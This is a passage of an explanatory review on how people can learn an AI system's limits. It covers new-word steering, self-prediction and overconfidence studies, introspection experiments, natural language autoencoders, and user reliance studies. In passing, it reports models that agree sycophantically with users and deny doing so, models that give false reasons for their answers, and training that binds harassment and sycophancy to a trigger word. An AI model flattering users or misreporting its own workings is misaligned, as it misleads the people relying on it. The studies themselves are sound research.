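Longer descriptions can mislead people too. The one for wrong answers recommends random strings of characters, misspellings and a tone of confused enthusiasm. It closed 127% of the gap, presumably because it produced worse answers than the examples did. A user who relied on it would look for gibberish and might trust a wrong answer written in good English.

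A related method converts a model's activations into plain text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activations from that text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* examines this method and doesn't classify even an implausible description as false, since it might still reflect the underlying computation. Accurate reconstruction, like passing the plug-in check, doesn't guarantee that a person will interpret the text correctly.

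### What later studies found

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) also compares new words with ordinary instructions. For short answers, a new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the instruction did better, closing 85.7% against the new word's 69.2%. When a prompt contained both new words, the child-friendliness score fell to 23.4%. When asked about the child-friendly word, the model sometimes made up more words, including "poornessily".

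New words can combine better when they are trained together. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained one word for short answers, one for answers with many numbers, and one for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. Prompts containing all three words had a combined score of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for prompts containing worked examples instead. Of all the concepts in the study, the third is the closest to one that people have no word for. The new word alone produced it 67% of the time, compared with 28% for worked examples.

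In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) trained words for skills separately and found that models could combine them without further training. They also found evidence that familiar words can work better than descriptions. Several models had to complete a logical operation on short strings of 0s and 1s after seeing three examples. Adding the name "XOR" (the operation that gives 1 when two digits differ) helped much more than describing the operation. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the name nor a description helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, so models have had far more practice with it. Neither models nor people have had any practice with a newly coined word.

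*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) also trains the model to produce its new word and recognise it. Given an answer, the model has to say whether the word applies, or which change would make it stop applying. The training uses about a thousand matched pairs of answers, with and without the trait the word names. Africa and Holmes aim to attach bad behaviour to a word during training and then remove the word, so that users can't trigger the behaviour. This worked well for reckless advice about extreme sports but failed for sycophancy and harassment. The recognition exercises are the part most relevant to teaching people, because a model that could reliably identify new examples of a concept could supply a user with practice material.

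None of these studies taught a person a new word. The model had to learn the words, and nearly all of them stood for concepts the researchers could already describe in English.

### Do existing words suffice?

Hewitt and colleagues argue in their position paper that new words are useful even if people can often extend their knowledge by combining words they already know into a longer description. They accept that some description may exist for any concept, but say long descriptions are cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to explain the idea every time, and could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

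The experiments with language models support the sceptic more than the averages in the table suggest. Most of the advantage of new words comes from one concept, the frequent use of "like". Without that row, the long descriptions close 92% of the gap and the new words 90%. Park and colleagues' instructions did about as well as their new words, or better. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the concepts came from English instructions.

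AlphaZero is a better example for Hewitt and colleagues, because the researchers could not adequately describe its concepts. But the grandmasters needed the examples to find the right moves, and a label would not have helped. It would have been useful afterwards, if two of them had wanted to discuss a new position.

Long descriptions in existing words don't help ordinary users either unless they know those words. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) proposes replacing loaded AI terms with literal ones. For "chain of thought", it suggests a phrase about intermediate sequences of tokens that improve next-token prediction. This avoids suggesting that the model thinks, but it doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what a token is.

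It therefore seems best to describe a system's limits in the user's concepts first and coin a word only if people will need it often. "Pages you would have to carry to the window" is long but clear, and the clerk can use it at once. If the office discusses such pages every day, somebody will probably shorten it to "window pages" without help from researchers.

### The cost of learning a concept

Adding a word to a model takes little compute. Park and colleagues trained 4,096 numbers, and each pass through the examples took 50 to 54 minutes on one modest graphics processor. The developer can then copy the result to every user of that model. Teaching people takes far more work, because each person has to learn separately. The grandmasters worked through 36 to 48 difficult puzzles each and still missed more than half of the final puzzles.

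Whether a lesson is worth it depends on how long it stays true. If learning takes L hours, saves s hours a week and remains valid for W weeks, the user gains only when

s × W > L

Suppose the clerk needs two hours to learn to recognise low contrast, and this saves her ten minutes of needless retyping a week. She breaks even after 12 weeks. If an update after eight weeks changes which forms the reader gets wrong, she has a net loss of 40 minutes.

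Concepts about users' own material are safer to teach than concepts about one model, because they can stay useful after an update. If the new version can read paler ink, "low contrast" still describes its errors, and a few new examples will show the user where the limit now lies. A word that means only "forms that version 3 misreads" becomes useless when version 4 arrives. Trained embeddings have a similar problem, since Africa and Holmes had to train a separate one for each of their three models.

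By default, the records office spends staff time on the lessons, while the supplier decides how often to change the system. The supplier could take on much of this work by keeping a fixed set of forms, running every new version on them, and sending the office pairs of forms for which the result has changed. It could also have the software measure contrast and flag doubtful pages, so that the clerk would not need the concept to know which results to check, though she would still need it to decide, before scanning, which boxes are worth sending.

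## Asking a model to describe its own limits

If the form reader runs on a language model that can also hold a conversation, the clerk could avoid most of this work by asking it, "Can you read old forms?" It will answer in her own words, without a list of predicates or a set of example pictures.

To describe its own limits well, a model has to predict where it will succeed, report correctly on its own workings if it gives a reason, and choose words the user will understand.

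### Predicting success before trying

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them try. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate.

Two scores describe such estimates. Here is an invented run of the form reader on five forms:

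| Form | Predicted chance of reading it correctly | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | correct |
| B | 90% | correct |
| C | 85% | misread |
| D | 80% | correct |
| E | 70% | misread |

The average prediction is 84%, but the reader got only 60% right, so it was overconfident by 24 percentage points. The other score, AUROC, measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures. There are six ways to pair a correct form with a misread one, and the correct form has the higher estimate in five of them, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. The clerk could use these estimates even though they are too high. If she checked every form below 87%, she would catch both errors and check only one form needlessly.

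Every model Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would succeed at. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at this. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine programming contracts in a row, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for a wrong one. The tasks were chosen so that a model could solve about half of them. A model that knew which ones it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract, and one that accepted everything would earn nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which tasks it would fail. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many as before and roughly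 broke even. All the models made fairly rational decisions given their estimates of their own success, so their poor choices came mainly from inaccurate estimates.

The third experiment used 499 longer software tasks, with up to 70 tool calls each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of finishing successfully. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they eventually failed. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and models with hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

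The newest models in that study date from late 2025. *Blind Spots* (2026), published in October, asked more recent models for the same kind of estimate on tasks an agent carries out by typing commands. All of the models were overconfident. The table gives the gap between predicted and actual success, in percentage points, for the least and most overconfident models and one in between.

| Model | First set of tasks | Harder set |
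|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

The models lowered their estimates on the harder set, but by less than their success rate fell. A records office could subtract a known gap between estimated and actual success from its reader's estimates. But it would have to measure the gap on its own forms, and again after each update, because the gap depends on the model and the difficulty of the work.

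A model's activations may predict its success better than its output does. In all nine combinations of model and environment tested in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), methods that used an agent's internal representations predicted its success better than methods based on output probabilities. Like the signal in *Stop Before You Fail*, such a forecast doesn't specify the conditions under which the agent succeeds or fails.

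### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

A model can predict its successes fairly well without knowing anything about itself, because some tasks are hard for every model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests for this with nine evaluations and twelve model versions, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It measures how each model behaves under various conditions, asks the model to predict those results, and compares its predictions with predictions that don't depend on self-knowledge.

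One evaluation measured how well the models did in different academic subjects. The table shows the correlation between several kinds of prediction and a model's actual results, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

| Basis of the prediction | Academic subjects | All nine evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| The model's estimate from a general description | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Its estimate after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.24 |
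| Its estimate for "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Other models' estimates about themselves, with the same questions | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual results | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI in general, and worse than looking at how other models had done. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of AI assistants, probably learned from text about them, but little knowledge of their own tendencies. The frontier models did not do detectably better, although the study could have missed a small improvement.

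For academic subjects, there was little self-knowledge to find. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own with

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation with other models' results and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.75, the share is 0.36. For academic subjects it was only about 0.04, because models largely find the same subjects hard. It reached about 0.97 in tests of how agents follow a policy, but there too the models' predictions about themselves correlated at only 0.11 with what they did. Part of the reason may be that they saw only the opening of each long interaction.

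If form readers resemble one another in the same way, the clerk would learn more from published results for other readers on faded forms than from asking her own reader. The office's error log would also help, and she could use any model to interpret it. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models a record of their own past behaviour, the models' predictions correlated at 0.19 with their other results. A separate model given the same record reached 0.28.

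The wording of the question also matters. When only a general description was given, asking which of two situations was more likely to produce a behaviour worked better than asking for a rate (0.22 against 0.04). Questions about "you" also produced more flattering answers than questions about AI in general, with lower predicted rates of harmful behaviour and higher predicted scores in academic subjects.

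Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may be able to report a property of a single response because the activations that produce the response represent that property. An error rate across thousands of cases is not present in any one run, so the model cannot report it in the same way. If this is right, a model is more likely to answer "Will you misread this form?" accurately than "Which forms do you misread?", but the clerk needs the answer to the second question to decide which boxes to send.

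The researchers also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict that behaviour, but the training changed it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

### Reporting an internal state

A model that explains why it fails is also making a claim about how it works, and that claim may be a plausible guess. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the correct answer came first in every example in the prompt. The models picked up the pattern and favoured the first answer, but when asked why, they generally gave other reasons.

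Researchers call the more hopeful view the privileged access hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as the claim that a suitably prompted model can draw on internal information about itself that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour.

The best-known test is in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He recorded a Claude model's activations for text in capital letters and subtracted those for an ordinary prompt, which left a pattern for "all caps". He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 said it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the pattern.

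At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time, and other models did it less often. Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes through an internal route, not through the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it, though he did not test this requirement directly. He calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may add invented details even to a correct report.

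Later studies narrowed the result. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models. These could detect that something unusual had happened but often could not identify it, and tended to guess common concrete words such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that left the activations unchanged and instead stated in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Neither could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart when asked to choose between them, so they may have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

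They also re-examined tests in which a model predicts labels researchers derived from its activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the models, so success didn't require access to the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites another negative result, in which models were no better at estimating their own temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) than that of other models.

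Other evidence is more favourable. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered models' hidden states while leaving the visible text unchanged, and found signs that models process information about the altered state before answering. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own workings did so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same workings. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices that followed a hidden preference. With enough training, the models could also describe the preference accurately, although they had not been trained to describe it. In the accurate models, deciding and reporting relied on more similar parts of the network than in the less accurate ones, which might help identify honest reports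 in other settings.

Models therefore seem to have some access to their internal states, though it is patchy and improves with training. But even an accurate report of an internal state would not necessarily reveal a limit. For example, a form reader that mistakes a faded 7 for a 1 could accurately report that it detected a 1.

### Turning activations into sentences

Engineers who can record a model's activations don't have to rely on its answers. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. An engineer could ask such an oracle whether the form reader had registered a smudge as ink.

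Either a "yes" or a "no" may be wrong. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words, so a "no" doesn't show that the information is absent. The answers also come without a measure of confidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways of adding one, using models trained to hold a secret word that never appeared in their output. For free-text answers, the best method was to ask twenty times and see how often the answers agreed.

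Questions can also suggest their own answers. An engineer who asks about a smudge has already mentioned one. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoids this by working without a question. One adapted copy of the model puts an activation into words, and another rebuilds it from them. Both first practise on summaries written by another model, which keeps the text readable, and then train together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. The score is

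1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Perfect rebuilding scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score does not prove that the text is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, just as a shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that developers validate released autoencoders with the same metric they trained them to improve.

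Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used other checks:

- **Editing the text.** When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet, the text suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to be about a mouse, rebuilt both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the new rhyme appeared.
- **Comparing the text with the input.** The texts made many false claims about what the model had read. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, as were claims that recurred at several points in the input.
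- **Looking for independent evidence.** An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

The Russian case comes closest to what a user needs because it produced a checkable cause of failure in plain words. The editing test, by contrast, shows only that a state affects the output, as Šekrst and Geld point out. That state might be a belief, a reading of the instructions or just a leaning towards some answer.

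An explanation can also be correct without revealing anything about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a language model given only the input text matched or beat earlier tools of this kind on a common test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a model with the full input would probably do well on their known-answer tests too. The tool also takes a lot of computation, because it writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation it explains. For now, it suits engineers looking for hypotheses better than clerks checking forms.

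### Rewriting an explanation for another reader

Once someone has found a true description, a language model can reword it for each reader. But the rewording can change the content, for example if the clerk's version said "old" instead of "faded".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured something similar when they checked whether their texts contained hidden codes. They rewrote the texts in several ways and had the second network rebuild the activations from the results. Paraphrasing, reordering the points and translating into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so rewording preserved most of the content. Cutting a text to two or three sentences reduced the score substantially, as did rewriting it to be more coherent, which removed contradictory claims. The more coherent version may be easier to read, but it loses contradictions that can warn a reader that the explanation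 is unreliable.

A network read the rewritten versions in that test, so the test can't show whether people understood them better. It also can't detect the clerk's problem, which depends on what she means by "old". The office could check for both by giving each person her own version and the same 100 forms, then asking her to mark the forms she expects the reader to get wrong. If the clerk and the archivist mark different forms, the rewriting has changed the content for at least one of them. Comparing their marks with the reader's actual errors would show whether either version helped.

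### Keeping a picture of the listener

A conversation allows the model to find out what the clerk means by "old" before it uses the word. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose building explanations around this. They contrast their approach with "inspective" methods, which open up the model and examine its parts. It has three components:

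1. The model takes the initiative, for example by offering a clarification the user didn't ask for.
2. The explanation develops over several turns, so that each side can correct misunderstandings.
3. The model keeps a picture of what the user knows and where she is confused, and uses it to improve her picture of the model.

The model's information about the user can be as simple as the earlier conversation, in which she may have mentioned that she shelves forms by age, or it can be an explicit record of what she has understood so far. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero, which the grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study did not have, that works out which ideas a chess player is nearly ready for and designs puzzles to teach those ideas.

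The paper is a proposal with hypothetical examples. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behaviour, so they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work and for models that might deceive. They also accept that models have little understanding of why they do well or badly, and may not know, for instance, that they handle long inputs poorly. They hope that a user's questions and test cases will help both the user and the model discover this. That seems possible if the model can try the cases and see the results, but conversation alone would add little to the generic self-descriptions that Blandfort and Pawar found.

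Evaluation is difficult because the user's replies are part of the method, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two clerks will ask different questions and get different explanations, and the same clerk might get a different one tomorrow. If a clerk then predicts the reader's errors better, the cause could be the model's representation of her, her own good questions or the extra time. One way to separate these causes is to give a second clerk the transcript of the first clerk's conversation. If the second clerk learns just as much from it, adapting to the individual user contributed little.

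Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether users can predict how the model will treat new cases or can improve the model. They would use language models to stand in for users in quick, cheap tests during development, but keep real users as the final standard. Because a conversation leaves no fixed explanation for others to criticise, they propose that the model write a summary at the end. For the records office, that summary would be the statement of limits, and staff could test it on forms as they would any other such statement.

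### When the user suggests the answer

Language models tend to agree with their users, a habit researchers call sycophancy. This is especially risky when a user asks about limits, because she usually already has a theory about them. If the reader tells the clerk that it has trouble with faded forms and she replies, "You mean the old ones", it may well agree. She will then have a false description of the limit, in her own words, that the system appears to have confirmed.

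When a model replaces "faded" with "old", it may be adapting to the user's vocabulary or giving in to her opinion. Keeping a detailed picture of her gives it more opportunity to do either. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model's picture of its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

The model can't reliably tell a user whether it is only agreeing to be polite. One of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The models almost always denied that they would do this when asked in advance, and Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject.

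The clerk can test whether the reader is just agreeing with her by telling it in one conversation that she suspects the old forms, and in a separate one that she suspects the new forms. If it agrees both times, its answer came from her. If it names faded forms both times, that suggestion is worth testing on a box of forms, preferably one with some faded new forms and some crisp old ones.

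## Measuring whether users can predict the system

A description of the form reader's limits has worked if the clerk can predict which forms the system will get wrong before she sees its output. Understanding a capability boundary in this way is different from being satisfied with an explanation, trusting the system, or feeling that one understands it.

Many studies measure only whether users feel they understand and trust a system. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested a language model's written explanations of charts about an AI system's outputs. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26. Neither rating measures whether people could predict the system better.

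People's ratings of an explanation may be unrelated to what they understood from it. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people read plain-language summaries, rated them and took a comprehension test. Their ratings and test scores were uncorrelated. Towers and colleagues found the same with explanations of a Ms. Pac-Man agent. Trust is also a poor measure of understanding, because a good explanation of a bad system should reduce trust.

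### Prediction, reliance and joint performance

Suppose the clerk looks through 100 new forms before scanning them and marks 30 that she expects the reader to get wrong. The reader then misreads 20 forms, 15 of which she had marked.

| | Reader is right | Reader is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk expected success | 65 | 5 |
| Clerk expected failure | 15 | 15 |

The clerk's predictions were right for 80 of the 100 forms. A colleague who expects success every time would also score 80% but miss every error. It is therefore better to report separately that the clerk caught 75% of the errors (15 of 20) and wrongly suspected 19% of the good readings (15 of 80).

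Reliance is how a user acts on her expectations of the system. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures them separately because a change that reduces one can increase the other. Reliance also depends on the stakes, so an official who calculates pensions may sensibly retype a form even if she thinks the system probably read it correctly.

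Joint performance is how well the person and the system do together. If the clerk types the 30 marked forms without a mistake and accepts the rest, 95 of the 100 records will be correct, compared with 80 for the reader alone. If she makes a mistake in 10 of the 30, only 85 will be correct, although she understands the reader just as well.

The timing of people's judgements also matters. In many experiments they see the output first and can spot an error from a surname like "Sm1th". Spotting such errors is useful, but it won't help the clerk decide which boxes to send.

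Some researchers ask people to predict the output itself. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants estimated both the correct value and the value the AI would predict, which separates knowledge of the task from knowledge of the system. The study compared three kinds of explanation with none. Counterfactual explanations state how the input would have to differ for the output to change, and only those that gave a range of values instead of a single one significantly improved people's understanding of the AI. For language models, a measure called counterfactual simulatability tests whether someone who has read an explanation of a model's answer can predict the model's answer to an altered question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies this measure to models' explanations of their own answers.

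### What people infer from a few answers

Most users never receive a description of a system's limits. They try a few questions and generalise from the answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this generalisation with questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

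People didn't change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those. BERT predicted whether people would revise their estimates on new pairs with an AUROC of 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5, so people generalise in fairly regular ways. BERT's predictions also suggest that a wrong answer changes people's minds more often than a right one (46% of the time against 32%).

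These regular generalisations are often wrong. For example, people who saw Llama-2 70B work out which position a footballer was playing became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it failed.

As a result, a better system can produce worse results. Suppose a clerk has a box of 100 forms, of which 50 are typed, 10 are handwritten in pencil and 40 are handwritten in ink. System A can read only the typed forms, and the clerk soon learns to send it only those, so all its output is correct. System B can also read pencil. The clerk sees it copy a pencil form correctly, concludes that it can read handwriting, and sends it the whole box. It gets the ink forms wrong, so 40% of its output is wrong, even though it can read every form that A can. Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one is right whenever the other is, as long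 as neither is always right or always wrong.

To look for the effect in real models, they scored eight of them with

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is BERT's estimate of the chance of success people would expect. The weight α is larger when mistakes are more serious. For a user who relies on the model only when she is at least 99% sure it will be right, α is 99. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible total.

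GPT-4 ranked first when the threshold was 50% or 90%, but last when it was 99%. The gap at 99% is tiny, with GPT-4 at 0.379 and the best model, Alpaca 7B, at 0.392, though the reversal has attracted attention. At such a high threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the wrong answers. The scores therefore mean that people would have given each model a chance of just over 60% of correctly answering the questions it got wrong. This overconfidence in all the models seems more important than their order.

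The models are long out of date, and people's expectations may have changed since. Vafa and colleagues also point out that they studied people in aggregate and showed them only one answer at a time.

Later work has looked at where users' expectations come from. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that a language model would find the same things difficult as a person does. That assumption is a poor guide to systems that excel at difficult benchmarks but fail some basic tasks, a pattern that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "jagged".

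In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected failures on easy tasks to discourage people more than failures on hard ones. They showed 577 adults in the United States ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

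The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. It differed by only about a cent between failures on easy diagrams and failures on hard ones, which was not statistically significant. If the tool had kept failing at the same rates, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so people adjusted their bids much less than the evidence justified. But some caution was reasonable because they had to write the prompts themselves.

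Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of failures as long as they can learn it. If so, a statement of limits could be useful even when the condition it gives is unintuitive, provided that condition is clear. But an average bid doesn't show whether people bid less for the diagrams that the tool would get wrong.

### Judging an answer after reading it

People also find it hard to judge an answer that is in front of them. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. The table shows how well each measure separated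 right answers from wrong ones (AUROC) when the model explained its answers in its usual way.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about their own reliability, but very little of it reached the reader. People were also overconfident about the multiple-choice answers. The choice of questions probably exaggerated this overconfidence, because the researchers included many that the models were unsure about, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of them right.

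In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements where the phrase matched the model's actual confidence. In these, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

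However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most didn't know the subjects, so even when they recognised a doubtful answer, they couldn't replace it with a better one. The clerk is in a stronger position because she can read the paper form herself.

### Teaching people where their expectations are wrong

A list of all a system's weaknesses would include many that its users already know. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, look only for groups of cases in which people rely on the AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should use it. For each case, their program needs to know whether people get it right alone, whether the AI does, and whether people choose to rely on the AI. It then looks for groups with a large gain:

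gain = errors under people's present habits − errors under a new rule

The rule is either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". Suppose the clerk trusts the AI to read all typed forms. In a group of 50 faded typed forms, the AI misreads 30, and she would mistype 2. The rule "ignore the AI" therefore has a gain of 28 for that group. The AI also misreads 40 of 50 forms in pencil, but she already types those herself, so a rule about pencil would gain nothing and she doesn't need a lesson on it.

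To find these groups, the program turns each case into a point in a space where similar cases lie close together. It searches for a centre and a radius that define a region with a large gain, and it can stretch or shrink each dimension of the space to get a better fit. The region must not be too small or too large, and the same rule should suit most of the cases in it. The program adds one region at a time, counting only the gain that earlier regions have not provided.

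A region defined by a centre and a radius means nothing to a user, so a language model has to describe it:

1. The language model receives short descriptions of 15 cases inside the region and 5 outside, and writes a sentence that distinguishes them.
2. The program finds the outside case that best fits the sentence and the inside case that fits it worst.
3. It adds both to the examples, and the language model revises the sentence. The last two steps can repeat several times.

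One region contained pictures of empty motorways at night. The first description mentioned the motorway, the night and the weather, but not the lack of traffic, because captions rarely mention what is absent. The program then found a picture of a busy city street at night, and the next descriptions mentioned that the road was clear. In another test, the method described a set of pictures as "fruit" without outside examples and as "apple" with them. On average, though, outside examples improved the descriptions only slightly.

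Before starting work, each user takes a short lesson on every region. She tries one case and finds out whether she and the AI got it right. She then reads the description and the rule, sees how often people and the AI are right in that region, and can browse more examples. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, about 50 people in each condition looked for traffic lights in blurred road pictures. In the second, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw live recommendations, which showed the rule and description next to the AI's answer whenever a case fell in one of the regions. The table gives the share of correct final answers.

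| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Lessons and live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Live recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Simpler lessons, without descriptions | 80.4% | – |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, the only statistically significant improvement over working with the AI without lessons (p = 0.042). They made no difference on exam questions. Live recommendations without lessons seemed to make exam results worse, lowering accuracy by about 5 points and adding 6 seconds per question, though the drop in accuracy was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Mozannar and colleagues think the lessons helped little on the exam questions because the AI was far better than the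 participants and its explanations often already included expressions of doubt.

It is less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement on traffic lights. The simpler lessons left out the descriptions but also used regions from a different program, so the comparison changed two things. The two groups differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. Each group would need about 300 people to detect a difference of that size reliably.

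The untaught group did receive a card listing the AI's accuracy on various kinds of picture, but part of it was useless. It listed 62% accuracy for pictures with one to four traffic lights and 86% for pictures with none. Using these figures required already knowing whether the picture contained a traffic light, which was the question. A card that used only conditions people could check, such as the time of day, might have narrowed the gap.

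In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe the regions in their own words. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better than the others. Their accurate descriptions may have helped them, or careful people may just do well at both tasks.

### Learning from experience with speech translation

People can also learn a system's limits by using it, provided they find out when it has failed. Han, Balepur and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (June 2026). They gave 45 people 16 short passages of spoken French with a machine translation into English. For each sentence, participants could accept the translation or ask for a professional one. A separate AI program then used the resulting text to answer a question about the passage, so participants couldn't answer from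 general knowledge.

A correct answer earned up to 12 points, with a deduction for each professional translation. In a four-sentence passage, replacing only the faulty sentence earned 9 points, replacing two sentences earned 6, and replacing all four earned none. Users lost 6 points if they missed the faulty sentence. The researchers measured "regret", the difference between the best possible score and the actual one, which should fall as people learn where the system fails.

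Regret fell over the 16 passages for people with fluent or intermediate French, but rose for those with only basic French, who began to request more translations to be safe. People learned most readily from awkward or incomplete English and from unclear audio, and had the most trouble learning from the topic. Most of the faulty translations were about sport and most of the good ones about science, but few participants seemed to use this pattern. No group was told about it, although it could have been explained in one sentence.

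Two groups of 15 got other kinds of help. One saw a transcript of the French, and the other saw probable errors in the English highlighted.

| Help | Average final score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 49.8 | 68.0% |
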